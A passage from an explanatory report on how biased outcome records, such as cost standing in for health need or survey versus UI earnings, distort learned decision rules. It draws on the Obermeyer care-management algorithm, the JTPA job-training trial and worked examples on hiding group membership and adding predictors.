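At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory tests and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Obermeyer and colleagues used estimates from earlier research to calculate that these two differences imply differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

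The tests are useful because a count of conditions includes only those that doctors have diagnosed. If Black patients' illnesses were more likely to go undiagnosed, the true gap at equal scores would be larger than one condition. Clinical devices and graders can also be biased, a problem covered in the section on measuring outcomes a second time.

But costs were almost the same for Black and White patients with equal scores. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A hospital that checked the algorithm only against costs would have found little wrong with it.

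The bias arises because Black patients cost less than similarly sick white patients. The average gap was $1,801 per year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

Overall averages would have hidden this gap. Black patients cost more on average, $8,442 a year compared with $7,540 for White patients, because they were sicker, with an average of 1.90 active conditions compared with 1.20. If the health system had spent as much on them as on White patients with the same number of conditions, their average cost would have been roughly $10,200.

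Lack of insurance cannot explain the gap, since everyone in the study was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty contributes, because transport, work and childcare can make it hard to see a doctor. Discrimination and distrust of the health system may also reduce the care that Black patients receive. The researchers cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Patients who saw a Black doctor accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care.

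The cost records may be accurate about spending, but they are a biased measure of need because unequal access to care lowers spending on Black patients. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) describes the result as a difference in the implicit threshold for referral. The cut-off on predicted cost is the same for everyone, but a Black patient typically has to be sicker to reach it.

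### How many places would change hands

To estimate the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated swapping White patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They continued until the patients at the margin were equally sick. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

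Each swap leaves the number of places unchanged, so about 29% of the programme's places would go to someone else. Because only 3% of patients are above the cut-off, about 0.9% of all patients would lose a place and another 0.9% would gain one, changing the decision for roughly 1.7% of patients.

The simulation probably overstates what a better algorithm could achieve, because it used each patient's actual illnesses that year, which an algorithm would have to predict from earlier claims. It also measured who was sicker, not who would gain more from the programme, so it cannot be used to calculate the value lost without an estimate of the programme's effect on each kind of patient.

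### Why ranking by level preserves the bias

A simplified example shows why the bias persists when care is allocated by recorded cost. Suppose a patient's need is measured by what their care would cost if spending followed illness in the same way for everyone, and recorded costs for Black patients are always $1,801 below that amount. A Black patient with a need of $12,000 then has a recorded cost of $10,199, so a less sick White patient whose need and recorded cost are both $11,000 goes first.

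A health system that ranks patients by predicted cost will put some Black patients too low, even if its predictions are perfect. As Obermeyer and colleagues put it, accurate prediction of costs "necessarily means being racially biased on health". Ranking by the programme's effect would avoid this problem if the racial gap in recorded cost were the same at every level of illness, because a level shift cancels out of the effect. But the real gap is an average, and it may grow with illness. It would then act partly as a scale bias, and ranking by effect would also put some Black patients too low.

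### Training on a different outcome

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own to see how much the choice of outcome mattered. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. They trained all three the same way on the same two thirds of the data, excluding race as an input, and tested them on the remaining third.

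The table shows what each model's highest-risk 3% of patients accounted for.

| Outcome used for training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting the outcome it was trained on, but all three did reasonably well on the others. The racial make-up of the groups they selected differed much more. The model trained on chronic conditions selected nearly twice as many Black patients as the one trained on total cost, and its group accounted for about 40% more of the chronic conditions. If benefit is proportional to illness, the same number of places could do roughly 40% more good.

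These models also give a more realistic estimate than the simulated swaps of the effect of changing the predicted outcome. Based on them, retraining could raise the Black share to about 27%, well short of the 46.5% in the simulation.

Basu, Hammarlund and colleagues, in *Understanding Algorithmic Discrimination in Health Economics Through the Lens of Measurement Errors*, distinguish between discrimination that comes from the scores and discrimination by the people who act on them. Obermeyer and colleagues had data on both stages, and found no clear evidence that doctors' judgement corrected the algorithm's mistakes by bringing more Black patients into the programme. Of the patients who entered, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random within each band of scores, at the rate the hospital actually enrolled them, would have given 18.3%. Their test could not distinguish this small difference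 from chance.

Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the Black share to 26.9% and nearly doubled the programme's share of all chronic conditions, from 3.3% to 6.4%. Ignoring the original scores and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health overall would have raised the Black share to 29.2% and the share of chronic conditions to 7.6%. Enrolment also depended on administrative criteria, such as whether the patient lived in a nursing home, so doctors were not responsible for the whole shortfall. But human review clearly did much less to correct the bias than predicting a better outcome would have.

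### Whether cost is a legitimate target

An insurer might want to predict cost itself, because care-management programmes exist partly to save money and the most expensive patients might offer the largest savings. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that this makes cost a reasonable choice. It was also the usual one. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. Hospitals, universities and government agencies used similar methods.

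"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" argues that extra-care programmes do not reduce all kinds of cost. They work mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put patients in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Enrolling a patient whose high costs are unavoidable therefore saves little, and even an insurer interested only in money would do better to predict avoidable cost. Patients selected by a model trained on avoidable cost accounted for 21.5% of all avoidable costs, compared with 18.7% for those selected by a model trained on total cost. The Black share of the selected group also rose from 14.1% to 21.0%, more than half of the increase produced by training on chronic conditions instead.

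This is a strong reply, although avoidable cost has its own problems. Black patients had higher emergency costs than White patients with the same number of conditions, perhaps because they got less care earlier. Avoidable cost may therefore overstate Black patients' illness relative to White patients', even if it is a good guide to where the programme could save money. It also measures how much a patient might cost in emergencies rather than how much the programme would save.

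The objection holds when an insurer forecasts next year's spending to set its budget. Cost is then the true outcome and the algorithm predicts it well, so there is no outcome measurement bias. The bias appears when an organisation uses the same forecast to decide who needs care, which was this algorithm's stated purpose. An organisation could openly choose to allocate its places to save money instead, but it would have to defend that choice, and total cost would still be a poor predictor of the savings.

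### Changes in practice and in US rules

After the study, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the same patients, predictors and training process. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

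This shows that the repair was technically easy, at least for this company, but not how much patients' care improved. The test measured chronic conditions, which are close to what the new index was designed to predict, and the researchers and the company were still planning to include such changes in a future version.

American regulators have since addressed clinical algorithms directly, but their position has become less clear. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under this law that bans discrimination through "patient care decision support tools" and requires health organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify relevant uses of them.

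The deadline for complying with these requirements was 1 May 2025. Around that time, the American College of Radiology warned that it was hard to tell how the department would enforce them. The government's priorities had changed, the department was reorganising, and several online guides to compliance had disappeared.

On 22 October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*. In a June 2026 statement, HHS (2026) described the ruling as one on gender-identity provisions. HHS confirmed in a formal notice that the other provisions remain in force, so the requirements for decision tools appear to stand.

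A new final rule under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, may matter more for algorithms like this one. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) explains that the department will no longer use "disparate impact" to determine whether discrimination has occurred. A practice has a disparate impact if it puts one group at a disadvantage, even if it applies the same formal criteria to everyone. The care-management algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. The case against it rests on its effects, so the rule probably makes this kind of bias harder to challenge under Title VI.

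### When enrolment changes the cost record

Correcting cost records for the gap between Black and White patients could repair much of the ranking by need. But the corrected costs could still mislead a health system about whether the programme works, or which patients it helps most, because the errors in the cost records also differ between enrolled and unenrolled patients.

Guerdan and colleagues calculated the error rates given earlier from a synthetic dataset that the 2019 team had released in place of confidential patient records. The dataset preserves the main statistical patterns of the real records. Guerdan and colleagues counted patients as having high recorded need if their costs were above the 55th percentile, and high true need if their number of active chronic conditions was above the 55th percentile. The table also gives the overall rates and the number of patients behind each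 figure.

| Patients | Number | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 48,784 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Not enrolled | 48,332 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Enrolled | 452 | 0.64 | 0.13 |

Guerdan and colleagues generated a second synthetic copy from the first to check that the difference was not an accident of the artificial data. The rates among enrollees were almost the same as in the first copy, at 0.65 and 0.14. This makes an accident less likely but adds no evidence from new patients.

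Now suppose that half of a group of patients truly have high need, and that enrolment itself causes the difference in error rates. The formula for yes/no outcomes gives the share with high recorded need:

without enrolment: 0.37 + (1 − 0.37 − 0.39) × 0.50 = 0.490

with enrolment, if it changes nothing: 0.64 + (1 − 0.64 − 0.13) × 0.50 = 0.755

A programme with no effect on health would appear to raise the share of patients with high need from 49% to 75.5%. If the programme reduced the true share from 50% to 30%, the recorded share under the same formula would still rise by 21.9 percentage points, to 70.9%.

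A rule that enrols patients only when the programme reduces recorded need would therefore turn everyone away. Of every 100 patients refused, 20 would remain in high need because they were not enrolled.

The reversal has two causes. Cost measures chronic illness so roughly that the real 20-point fall lowers the recorded share by only 4.6 points, from 75.5% to 70.9%. The change in error rates then raises that share by 26.5 points.

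Correcting for group alone does not solve this. An analyst might estimate one pair of error rates for Black patients and another for White patients, without separating enrolled patients from the rest. Nearly all patients are outside the programme, so both pairs would mostly describe unenrolled patients. Suppose both groups have the overall rates of 0.37 and 0.38. The analyst would then estimate true need by subtracting 0.37 from the recorded share and dividing by 0.25.

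For patients outside the programme, this gives (0.49 − 0.37)/0.25, or 48%, which is close to the true 50%. For those in the programme, it gives (0.709 − 0.37)/0.25, or 136%, which is impossible. Using the enrollees' own rates gives the correct answer, (0.709 − 0.64)/0.23, or 30%. A correction therefore has to account for enrolment as well as group. Guerdan and colleagues developed a method with separate error rates for treated and untreated people and tested it on data from a health-insurance lottery in Oregon, which a later section describes.

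None of this undermines the original finding about race. Enrollees made up only about 1% of the patients, so they had little influence on the comparison at equal scores. Obermeyer and colleagues also tested for large effects of the programme on their health measures and found none. Guerdan and colleagues add that the 2019 team looked for differences in the programme's effects by race and found none. They conclude that the 2019 study's main results are unlikely to change.

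The calculation above is less secure because the hospital selected enrollees partly for their high predicted costs. A patient with few chronic conditions who was selected for this reason would probably have had high costs anyway, and so counted as a false positive with or without the programme. Selection could also explain why the records missed so few enrollees with high need.

If selection explained the whole difference, the enrollees' error rates would have been 0.64 and 0.13 even without the programme. Their recorded need would then fall from 75.5% to 70.9% when their true need fell from 50% to 30%. The programme would correctly appear helpful, but its measured benefit would be less than a quarter of its real benefit.

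The sign reverses if enrolment itself accounts for more than 4.6 of the 26.5 points, about a sixth of the difference. That condition seems easy to meet for a programme that gives people more care, but the hospital's data cannot show whether it holds. Assigning places by lottery and then measuring both costs and health could settle the question.

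## Job training: the same programme judged by two earnings records

The National JTPA Study, the job-training trial introduced earlier, came close to the test that the care-management programme lacked. A lottery decided who could enter the programme, and researchers then measured earnings in two ways. One record came from interviews with the people in the trial, and the other from employers, who report each worker's pay every quarter to the state agencies that run unemployment insurance (UI). Y* is what a person really earned, and either record can serve as Y.

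Comparing the two earnings records shows which decisions depend on the choice of record, but not which decisions were wrong, because nobody knows which record is closer to the truth.

### The trial

The study began in 1986 and covered poor adults and young people who had left school. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *The National JTPA Study* (1993), before the lottery, staff in 16 local areas checked that applicants were eligible and recommended services such as classroom training, on-the-job training or help finding work.

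Of the people the lottery admitted, 36% never enrolled, although staff gave about half of these people some help, such as referring them to an employer. GAO (1996), the audit office of the US Congress, points out that many members of the control group got some training elsewhere. The effects below are therefore those of being offered a place, and the effects of the training itself may well be larger.

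### Why each record errs

UI reports leave out self-employed people, most independent contractors, federal and railway employees, and anyone working in another state. A wrong Social Security number can also remove a whole job from someone's record. Employers have a reason to under-report wages because they pay UI tax on them. Hotz and Scholz's *Measuring Employment and Income for Low-Income Populations with Administrative and Survey Data* describes detailed audits of 875 Illinois employers in 1987, 45% of whom had made some under-reporting error. Projected nationally, the audits implied that employers had left out 11.1 million workers, or 13.6% of the total. About half of the under-reporting came from workers whom employers had treated as independent contractors.

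In principle the survey covers all these jobs, but it relies on people's memories and willingness to answer. In 22% to 33% of quarters, depending on the group, the two records disagreed about whether a person had worked at all. When only the survey showed a job, average pay was more than twice as high as when only the UI reports showed one. The U.S. Department of Labor suggests that people forget short or badly paid jobs, while the UI system misses fairly ordinary ones, perhaps because of errors in Social Security numbers.

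About 15% of the sample did not complete the first survey. Among adult women, this non-response depended on treatment. In the UI reports, women who had been offered a place earned an average of $4,154 in the first year if they answered the survey and only $2,950 if they did not. In the control group, the figures were much closer, at $3,695 and $3,481. The survey was therefore missing lower-earning women mainly from the treatment group, which inflated the programme's measured effect by an estimated $86 a year. When the researchers filled in the missing earnings from UI reports, the estimated gain for women over 18 months fell from $645 to $539.

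### Earnings and effects in the two records

*Measuring Program Impacts on Earnings and Employment* (Kornfeld and Bloom, 1999) compared the records for 12,318 people in 12 of the areas. The table gives the paper's figures for average quarterly earnings, as Hotz and Scholz reprint them. Each effect is the average for people offered a place minus the average for the control group.

| Group | People | Survey: offered | Survey: control | Survey effect | UI: offered | UI: control | UI effect |
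|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult women | 4,943 | $1,294 | $1,141 | +$153 | $1,048 | $922 | +$126 |
| Adult men | 3,651 | $1,917 | $1,824 | +$93 | $1,456 | $1,398 | +$58 |
| Young women | 2,113 | $951 | $949 | +$2 | $701 | $700 | +$1 |
| Young men, no prior arrest | 1,225 | $1,556 | $1,655 | −$99 | $1,015 | $1,103 | −$88 |
| Young men, prior arrest | 386 | $1,282 | $1,531 | −$249 | $759 | $760 | −$1 |

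Survey earnings are higher in every row, even after Kornfeld and Bloom halved reported overtime pay, which separate research suggested respondents exaggerated. Most of the remaining gap is in pay per worker, since the two records show similar employment rates.

Much of the gap between the two records cancels when we subtract the control group's average earnings from the average for those offered a place. For adult men, the UI average is $461 below the survey average among those offered a place and $426 below it in the control group, so the UI estimate of the programme's effect is only $35 lower than the survey estimate. Kornfeld and Bloom found that the effects were "usually comparable". In a 1997 working paper, they called UI reports a valid alternative to surveys for many groups of low-income people, and named a small subgroup of young men as the exception.

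Both columns leave out people who did not answer the survey, so the two records can give similar estimates and still share an error. The non-response problem among adult women would raise the estimated effect for them in both columns.

### The rules that follow from each record

If the programme were free, the sign rule would offer places to the same groups under both records: adult women, adult men and young women, but neither group of young men. The estimated gain for young women is only a dollar or two. The records would disagree about young women if the outcome were employment instead of earnings. The survey shows a gain of 0.7 percentage points and the UI reports show a loss of 0.6, although both are too small to mean much.

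Suppose a place on the programme costs $75 per person per quarter. This is close to the real average cost of $774 per person, which comes to $77 a quarter over the 30 months that Kitagawa and Tetenov studied. Adult women gain more than the cost in both records. Adult men's gain exceeds the cost in the survey, at $93, but falls short of it in the UI reports, at $58.

The choice of record changes the decision for adult men, who are 30% of the people in the comparison. A rule learned from UI reports excludes them, which loses $18 a quarter per man if the survey is right. A rule learned from the survey admits them, which loses $17 a quarter per man if the UI reports are right. Averaged over everyone in the comparison, either mistake costs about $5 per person per quarter.

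The result also depends on how long the gains last. Kornfeld and Bloom's averages cover about five and a half quarters per person. If the gains stopped there, they would have to average $141 a quarter to cover the $774. Men would then fail the test in both records, while women would pass in the survey, with a gain of $153, and fail in the UI reports, with a gain of $126. GAO followed the trial's participants in a third record, Social Security earnings, and found some positive effects in the first years after training but no significant effect on earnings or employment after five years.

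An organisation with a limited number of places would give them first to women, then to men, then to young women, whichever earnings record it uses. The two records disagree on the order of the two groups of young men. Those with a prior arrest lose the most from the programme according to the survey, but almost nothing according to the UI reports. A budget rule excludes both groups, so this reversal matters only if the organisation has to reserve places for young men, for example as a condition of a grant. Ranking them by the UI reports would then lose $150 a quarter per place if the survey is right, and ranking them by the survey would lose $87 if the UI reports are right.

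The reversal matters more for a level rule that serves the lowest earners first. In the survey's control group, adult women earn $1,141 a quarter and young men with a prior arrest earn $1,531, so the women go first. In the UI reports, the women earn $922 and the young men $760, so the young men go first. Switching from the survey to UI reports would therefore move places from the group that gains most to a group that does not gain in either record. Each place moved would reduce total earnings by $402 a quarter if the survey's effect estimates are used, or $127 if the UI estimates are used.

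### Scale and treatment-dependent differences

The table also shows what kind of bias lies behind each change. Take the survey as the yardstick for the moment, without assuming that it is right. Let s₀ be average UI earnings divided by average survey earnings in the control group, and s₁ the same ratio among people offered a place. Then

UI effect = s₀ × survey effect + (s₁ − s₀) × average survey earnings of those offered a place

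The first term is the effect we would see if UI reports captured the same share of earnings in both arms (scale bias). The second is the part that depends on treatment.

| Group | Survey effect | Effect after scaling only | Treatment-dependent part | UI effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult women | +$153 | +$124 | +$2 | +$126 |
| Adult men | +$93 | +$71 | −$13 | +$58 |
| Young women | +$2 | +$1 | $0 | +$1 |
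| Young men, no prior arrest | −$99 | −$66 | −$22 | −$88 |
| Young men, prior arrest | −$249 | −$124 | +$123 | −$1 |

For adult women, the two records differ almost entirely in scale. Scale also explains most of the difference for adult men, and it alone would change their decision, because it lowers their effect to $71, which is below the cost. The treatment-dependent part of the difference lowers the effect further.

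Scaling cannot explain the reversal among young men, because it would leave those with a prior arrest at −$124 and the others at −$66, the same order as in the survey. The order changes because, among young men with a prior arrest, UI reports capture 50% of survey earnings in the control group but 59% in the group offered a place. Using the UI reports as the reference instead changes the amounts, but the order still reverses only because of the treatment-dependent part.

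Tax records give a partial check on how much pay the UI reports miss. Employers gain nothing by hiding wages from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), because wages are a deductible expense. Kornfeld and Bloom found that average earnings reported to the IRS ranged from 1.14 times the UI average for adult women to 1.25 times for young men. They concluded that pay missing from the UI reports made up about half of the gap between those reports and the survey. Out-of-state jobs did not explain the gap, and jobs outside the UI system explained only a little of it.

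If the IRS figures were right and the shortfall were the same in both arms, the adult men's $58 would rise to between $66 and $73. That is still below $75, but close enough that a slightly cheaper programme would pass. The IRS figures would also miss any wages employers paid entirely off the books, so the true gain could be higher.

The scale factor also varied by area. Hotz and Scholz report that survey earnings for adult men ranged from 1.16 to 1.72 times UI earnings across the areas. A $93 gain in the survey would appear in UI reports as about $80 where the ratio was lowest and $54 where it was highest. A government that used UI reports to decide which local programmes to fund could therefore keep one and close another that worked equally well.

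### Which differences exceed chance

Kornfeld and Bloom's table of effects gives no standard errors, which measure how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample. But the U.S. Department of Labor ran significance tests on an earlier version of the comparison, which covered the first year after the lottery in 14 areas and treated young men as one group.

| Group | Survey effect, first year | UI effect, first year |
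|---|---|---|
| Adult women | +$566 (significant at 1%) | +$399 (significant at 1%) |
| Adult men | +$352 (not significant) | +$194 (not significant) |
| Young women | +$6 (not significant) | +$21 (not significant) |
| Young men | −$555 (significant at 10%) | −$240 (not significant) |

None of the four differences between the records was statistically significant, even at the lenient 10% level. That includes the difference in the size of the programme's benefit to adult women, although the benefit itself was significant in both records.

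The test results also put limits on the standard errors. An estimate is significant at the 10% level when it is at least about 1.645 times its standard error. The survey effect of $352 for adult men was not significant at that level, so its standard error must be above $213. The programme costs $75 a quarter, or $300 a year. The survey effect for men exceeds that cost by $52, less than a quarter of one standard error. The effect in the UI reports falls short of it by $106, which is also less than one standard error. The two records lead to opposite decisions about men, but neither supports its decision strongly.

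The gap for young men with a prior arrest is harder to judge. It is by far the largest, at $248 a quarter, and it also appeared in the first-year data. But the group has only 386 people, the significance test was not run on it separately, and comparing five groups makes it more likely that one result will be extreme by chance. Such estimates can also be unstable. For the other young men, the first-year loss was larger in the UI reports ($277) than in the survey ($185), the opposite of the order in Kornfeld and Bloom's longer comparison.

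A further weakness is that the researchers formed this group using a question about prior arrests in the follow-up survey, asked months after the lottery. If the programme affected who answered the survey or who admitted to an arrest, the arrested young men in the two arms would no longer be comparable, despite the lottery. The Department found nothing implausible in the jobs these young men reported, mostly low-paid service work, but advised readers to treat the survey estimate with caution.

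### The earnings behind the learned JTPA rules

Kitagawa and Tetenov learned their JTPA rules from earnings over 30 months, a period for which the trial's evaluators had already combined the two records. *Do Estimated Impacts on Earnings Depend on the Source of the Data* (Barnow and Greenberg, 2015) explains the method. Four of the 16 areas had no usable UI reports, so the evaluators relied on the survey there. In the other 12, they used UI reports for people who did not take part in the second survey, which went to fewer than 30% of adults. They also reduced reported overtime pay and multiplied UI earnings by the ratio of average survey earnings to average UI earnings. Kitagawa and Tetenov most likely used this combined measure, in which case their rules reflect both records.

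Multiplying all UI earnings by a common factor removes the difference in scale only if the ratio of survey to UI earnings is the same for everyone. The individual records suggest that it varies. Among adult women, about a third had higher earnings in the UI reports than in the survey, while 11% had survey earnings more than $1,000 a quarter above their UI earnings. If these gaps vary with schooling or prior earnings, the two characteristics in Kitagawa and Tetenov's rules, a common factor would leave the rule biased. For example, UI reports may miss a larger share of pay for people with unstable work histories. Their gains from training would then look too small, and the rule would admit too few of them. A simple check would be to learn the rule separately from survey and UI earnings for the same people and compare the cut-offs.

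### Other experiments with two records

The JTPA trial is an unusually favourable case. Barnow and Greenberg reviewed eight experiments that estimated earnings effects from both a survey and administrative records, and found substantial differences between the two estimates in every experiment except JTPA. Surveys usually gave the larger gains, although many of the differences were not statistically significant. Barnow and Greenberg distinguish "balanced" errors, which change earnings by the same proportion in both arms, from "unbalanced" errors, which do not. These correspond to scale bias and treatment-dependent bias, respectively.

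The clearest example is Job Corps, a training programme for disadvantaged young people. It raised 1998 earnings by $972 according to a survey, but by $220 according to Social Security records. Correcting for non-response lowered the survey figure to $682. Survey earnings were also 1.68 times Social Security earnings in the treatment group, compared with 1.62 times in the control group. Removing this small imbalance lowered the estimated effect by almost $300, to $388. The two records then showed similar percentage gains, 4.2% and 3.9%, so most of the remaining dollar gap arose because the survey recorded higher earnings in both groups. This second correction assumes that errors in the Social Security records do not depend on treatment.

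The treatment can give people a reason to misreport. In the American income maintenance experiments, treated families received payments that fell as their earnings rose, so they, unlike control families, could gain by understating their earnings. In two of these experiments, the payments appeared to reduce earnings more in survey data than in employers' reports.

Non-response can distort an estimate as much as misreporting can. A British programme was meant to help single mothers stay in work and advance. Among those who answered a survey, it appeared to raise earnings by £2,018 over four tax years. Among all mothers in the target group, the gain was £539. Both figures come from the same administrative records, so the whole difference is due to who answered.

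*Decomposing Differences in Impacts on Survey- and Administrative-Measured Earnings*, a study of a job-training voucher experiment, found that average earnings differed between the two records mainly because some people appeared as employed in only one of them, whereas the estimated effects differed mainly because the records showed different pay for people employed in both. Holding more than one job contributed to these pay differences. An analyst who corrected only for missing jobs could therefore bring the averages together and still leave much of the error in the effects.

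Administrative records can also give different results from one another. *Do Employment-Related Outcomes Differ Depending on Which Data Source Is Used* (van Dok and Schaberg, 2023) compares five sources of employment data for about 4,000 single parents in a welfare-to-work trial in Portland, Oregon. Between the fifth and eighth years, Oregon-only records showed a statistically significant gain in employment, while national records did not. This would happen if control group members were more likely to find work in other states, because they would appear unemployed in the Oregon records.

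An earlier five-year analysis of survey respondents in the same trial found that the programme group had a higher employment rate than the control group according to the survey, but a lower one according to administrative records. If the programme were free and its goal were employment, the sign rule would have admitted these parents based on the survey and refused them based on the administrative records.

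## Why hiding group membership, adding data or equalising rates does not repair the rule

Few organisations have a second record of outcomes to compare with the first, as the JTPA researchers did. An organisation that suspects its outcome data are unfair to one group may try something easier, such as deleting group membership from the data, collecting more data, or requiring the rule to treat every group at the same rate. All three leave the recorded outcomes as biased as before. These changes sometimes improve the rule's decisions, but they can also make them worse.

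### Hiding group membership

Suppose the clinic's rule may not use group membership. It then has a single effect for everyone with the same known characteristics x, and that effect is an average across the groups. If a lottery with equal odds decided who got the programme, the recorded effect is

τ(x) = P(A | x) τ_A + P(B | x) τ_B

Here P(B | x) is the share of people with characteristics x who belong to B, and τ_B is B's recorded effect.

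When the assessor multiplies B's scores by 0.6, B's recorded effect shrinks from 12 to 7.2, while A's stays at 10. The clinic serves two equally large districts, and its rule may use a patient's district.

| District | Recorded effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern (80% B) | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 7.2 = 7.76 | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 12 = 11.6 |
| Western (20% B) | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7.2 = 9.44 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.4 |

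At a cost of 8, the clinic refuses every patient in the eastern district, although the programme does more good there. The assessor scored the district's A patients accurately, but they are refused too, and each misses out on a net gain of 2 points. Each B patient misses out on 4, so the average loss in the district is 3.6 points.

Hiding the group does help the B patients in the western district. A rule that could use group membership would refuse B patients in both districts and lose an average of 2 points per patient, while the blind rule loses 1.8. Both rules make the wrong decision for half of the patients. If places are scarce, the blind rule serves the western district first and loses 1.2 points per place, compared with 2 points for a rule that can use the group.

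So hiding the group reduces the bias, but by less when the remaining characteristics predict group membership better. If everyone in the eastern district belonged to B and everyone in the western district to A, the blind rule would make the same decisions as one that could use the group. Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2024) give the same warning about variables that act as proxies for a hidden variable in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*.

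Detailed data usually contain many proxies for group membership. Isley and colleagues tested this on applications to a master's programme. Given a random man and a random woman, a model using only a numerical summary of their application documents correctly identified which was which 99.6% of the time. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender, the figure was still 81.2%.

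Bearth, Lechner and colleagues found something similar in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025), when they learned rules for assigning unemployed people in Switzerland to job programmes. They measured the association between a person's programme and their gender and nationality on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Barring the rule from using gender and nationality reduced the association only from 0.459 to 0.266. When they learned the rules from employment in later months, barring these characteristics made the association stronger.

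The effect of hiding group membership also depends on whether the organisation hides it from the rule or from the analyst. Bearth and colleagues used gender and nationality to estimate the programmes' effects, then barred the rule from using them. An analyst who cannot see group membership may have to pool the groups, and then even a level shift no longer cancels if past treatment rates differed between them.

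### More people

A larger sample reduces chance error, but the estimate still converges to the recorded effect instead of the true one. Suppose the clinic can use group membership and runs a trial that estimates B's recorded effect of 7.2 with a standard error of 2 points. The clinic should treat B, because its true effect of 12 exceeds the cost of 8.

| Size of trial | Standard error | Chance that the clinic treats B |
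|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 34% |
| 4 times as large | 1 | 21% |
| 16 times as large | 0.5 | 5% |

In the small trial, chance error sometimes pushes the estimate above 8, which leads to the right decision for B. This almost never happens in the large trial, so B's expected loss rises from 2.6 to 3.8 points per member. With accurate scores and the same standard errors, the chance of the right decision would be 98% in the small trial and close to 100% in the large one. The clinic cannot tell from its standard errors whether its scores are accurate, because the standard errors shrink in the same way in both cases.

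### More predictors

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that adding predictors to the data, rather than cases, can also make a model worse when the recorded outcome is biased. This is an exception to the usual advice to give a model every available predictor because it can ignore the useless ones.

Their main example is the risk scores that American judges use when deciding whether to detain someone before trial. Y* is whether the person will commit another offence, and Y is whether the police will arrest them again. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably offended less, because it takes fewer offences there to build up the same record. If the neighbourhood has little influence on offending, that person is also less likely to offend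 in future, but heavy policing makes another arrest more likely. A model trained on arrests, with neighbourhood as an input, therefore raises the risk score of the person who poses less risk.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Leaving out an extra predictor reduces the average squared error in predicting the true outcome if, among people who are alike on all the other predictors, it goes with higher recorded outcomes but lower true outcomes, or the reverse. The result assumes that the prediction is linear in the extra predictor. An analyst can compute how the predictor relates to the recorded outcome, but usually has to assume how it relates to the true one.

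They also prove that extra predictors do no harm if the recorded outcome equals the true outcome plus an error unrelated to any of the predictors. This condition covers random noise and a shift that is the same for everyone. Extra predictors can do harm when the predictors help to predict the error.

The researchers tested the condition on records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted rearrest from age and the number of past arrests, and a larger model also used whether the arrest was in a heavily policed area. The records included actual rearrests, but the researchers had to simulate offences because no record shows who offended without being caught. The smaller model predicted offending better when they assumed that, at the same age and number of past arrests, people arrested in heavily policed areas offend less, while the larger model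 did better when they assumed that these people offend sufficiently more. Arrest data can't show which assumption is right, so the test doesn't establish whether to drop the neighbourhood in practice.

Their health example needs less guesswork because it includes a measure of need. They trained two models to predict cost on the synthetic version of the care-management data. One used 150 predictors, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic details. For every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more of the patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the following year. It also selected more Black patients. The smaller model was still trained on the wrong outcome, but its predictors contained less information about what made cost differ from need.

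The clinic's districts also meet the condition. Districts with a larger share of B have a smaller recorded effect and a larger true effect. If the clinic drops the district as well as the group, it has a single recorded effect of 8.6 for everyone and treats all its patients, which is the correct decision.

But this success depends on the programme's cost. If the cost were 9 points, a clinic that ignored the district would refuse everyone and lose 2 points per patient. A rule that used the district would still treat the western patients and lose only 1.3. Ignoring the district reduces the average squared error of the estimated effects from 7.8 to 6.1, but it makes the decisions worse because it puts both estimates on the wrong side of the threshold.

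### Choosing predictors with a rubric

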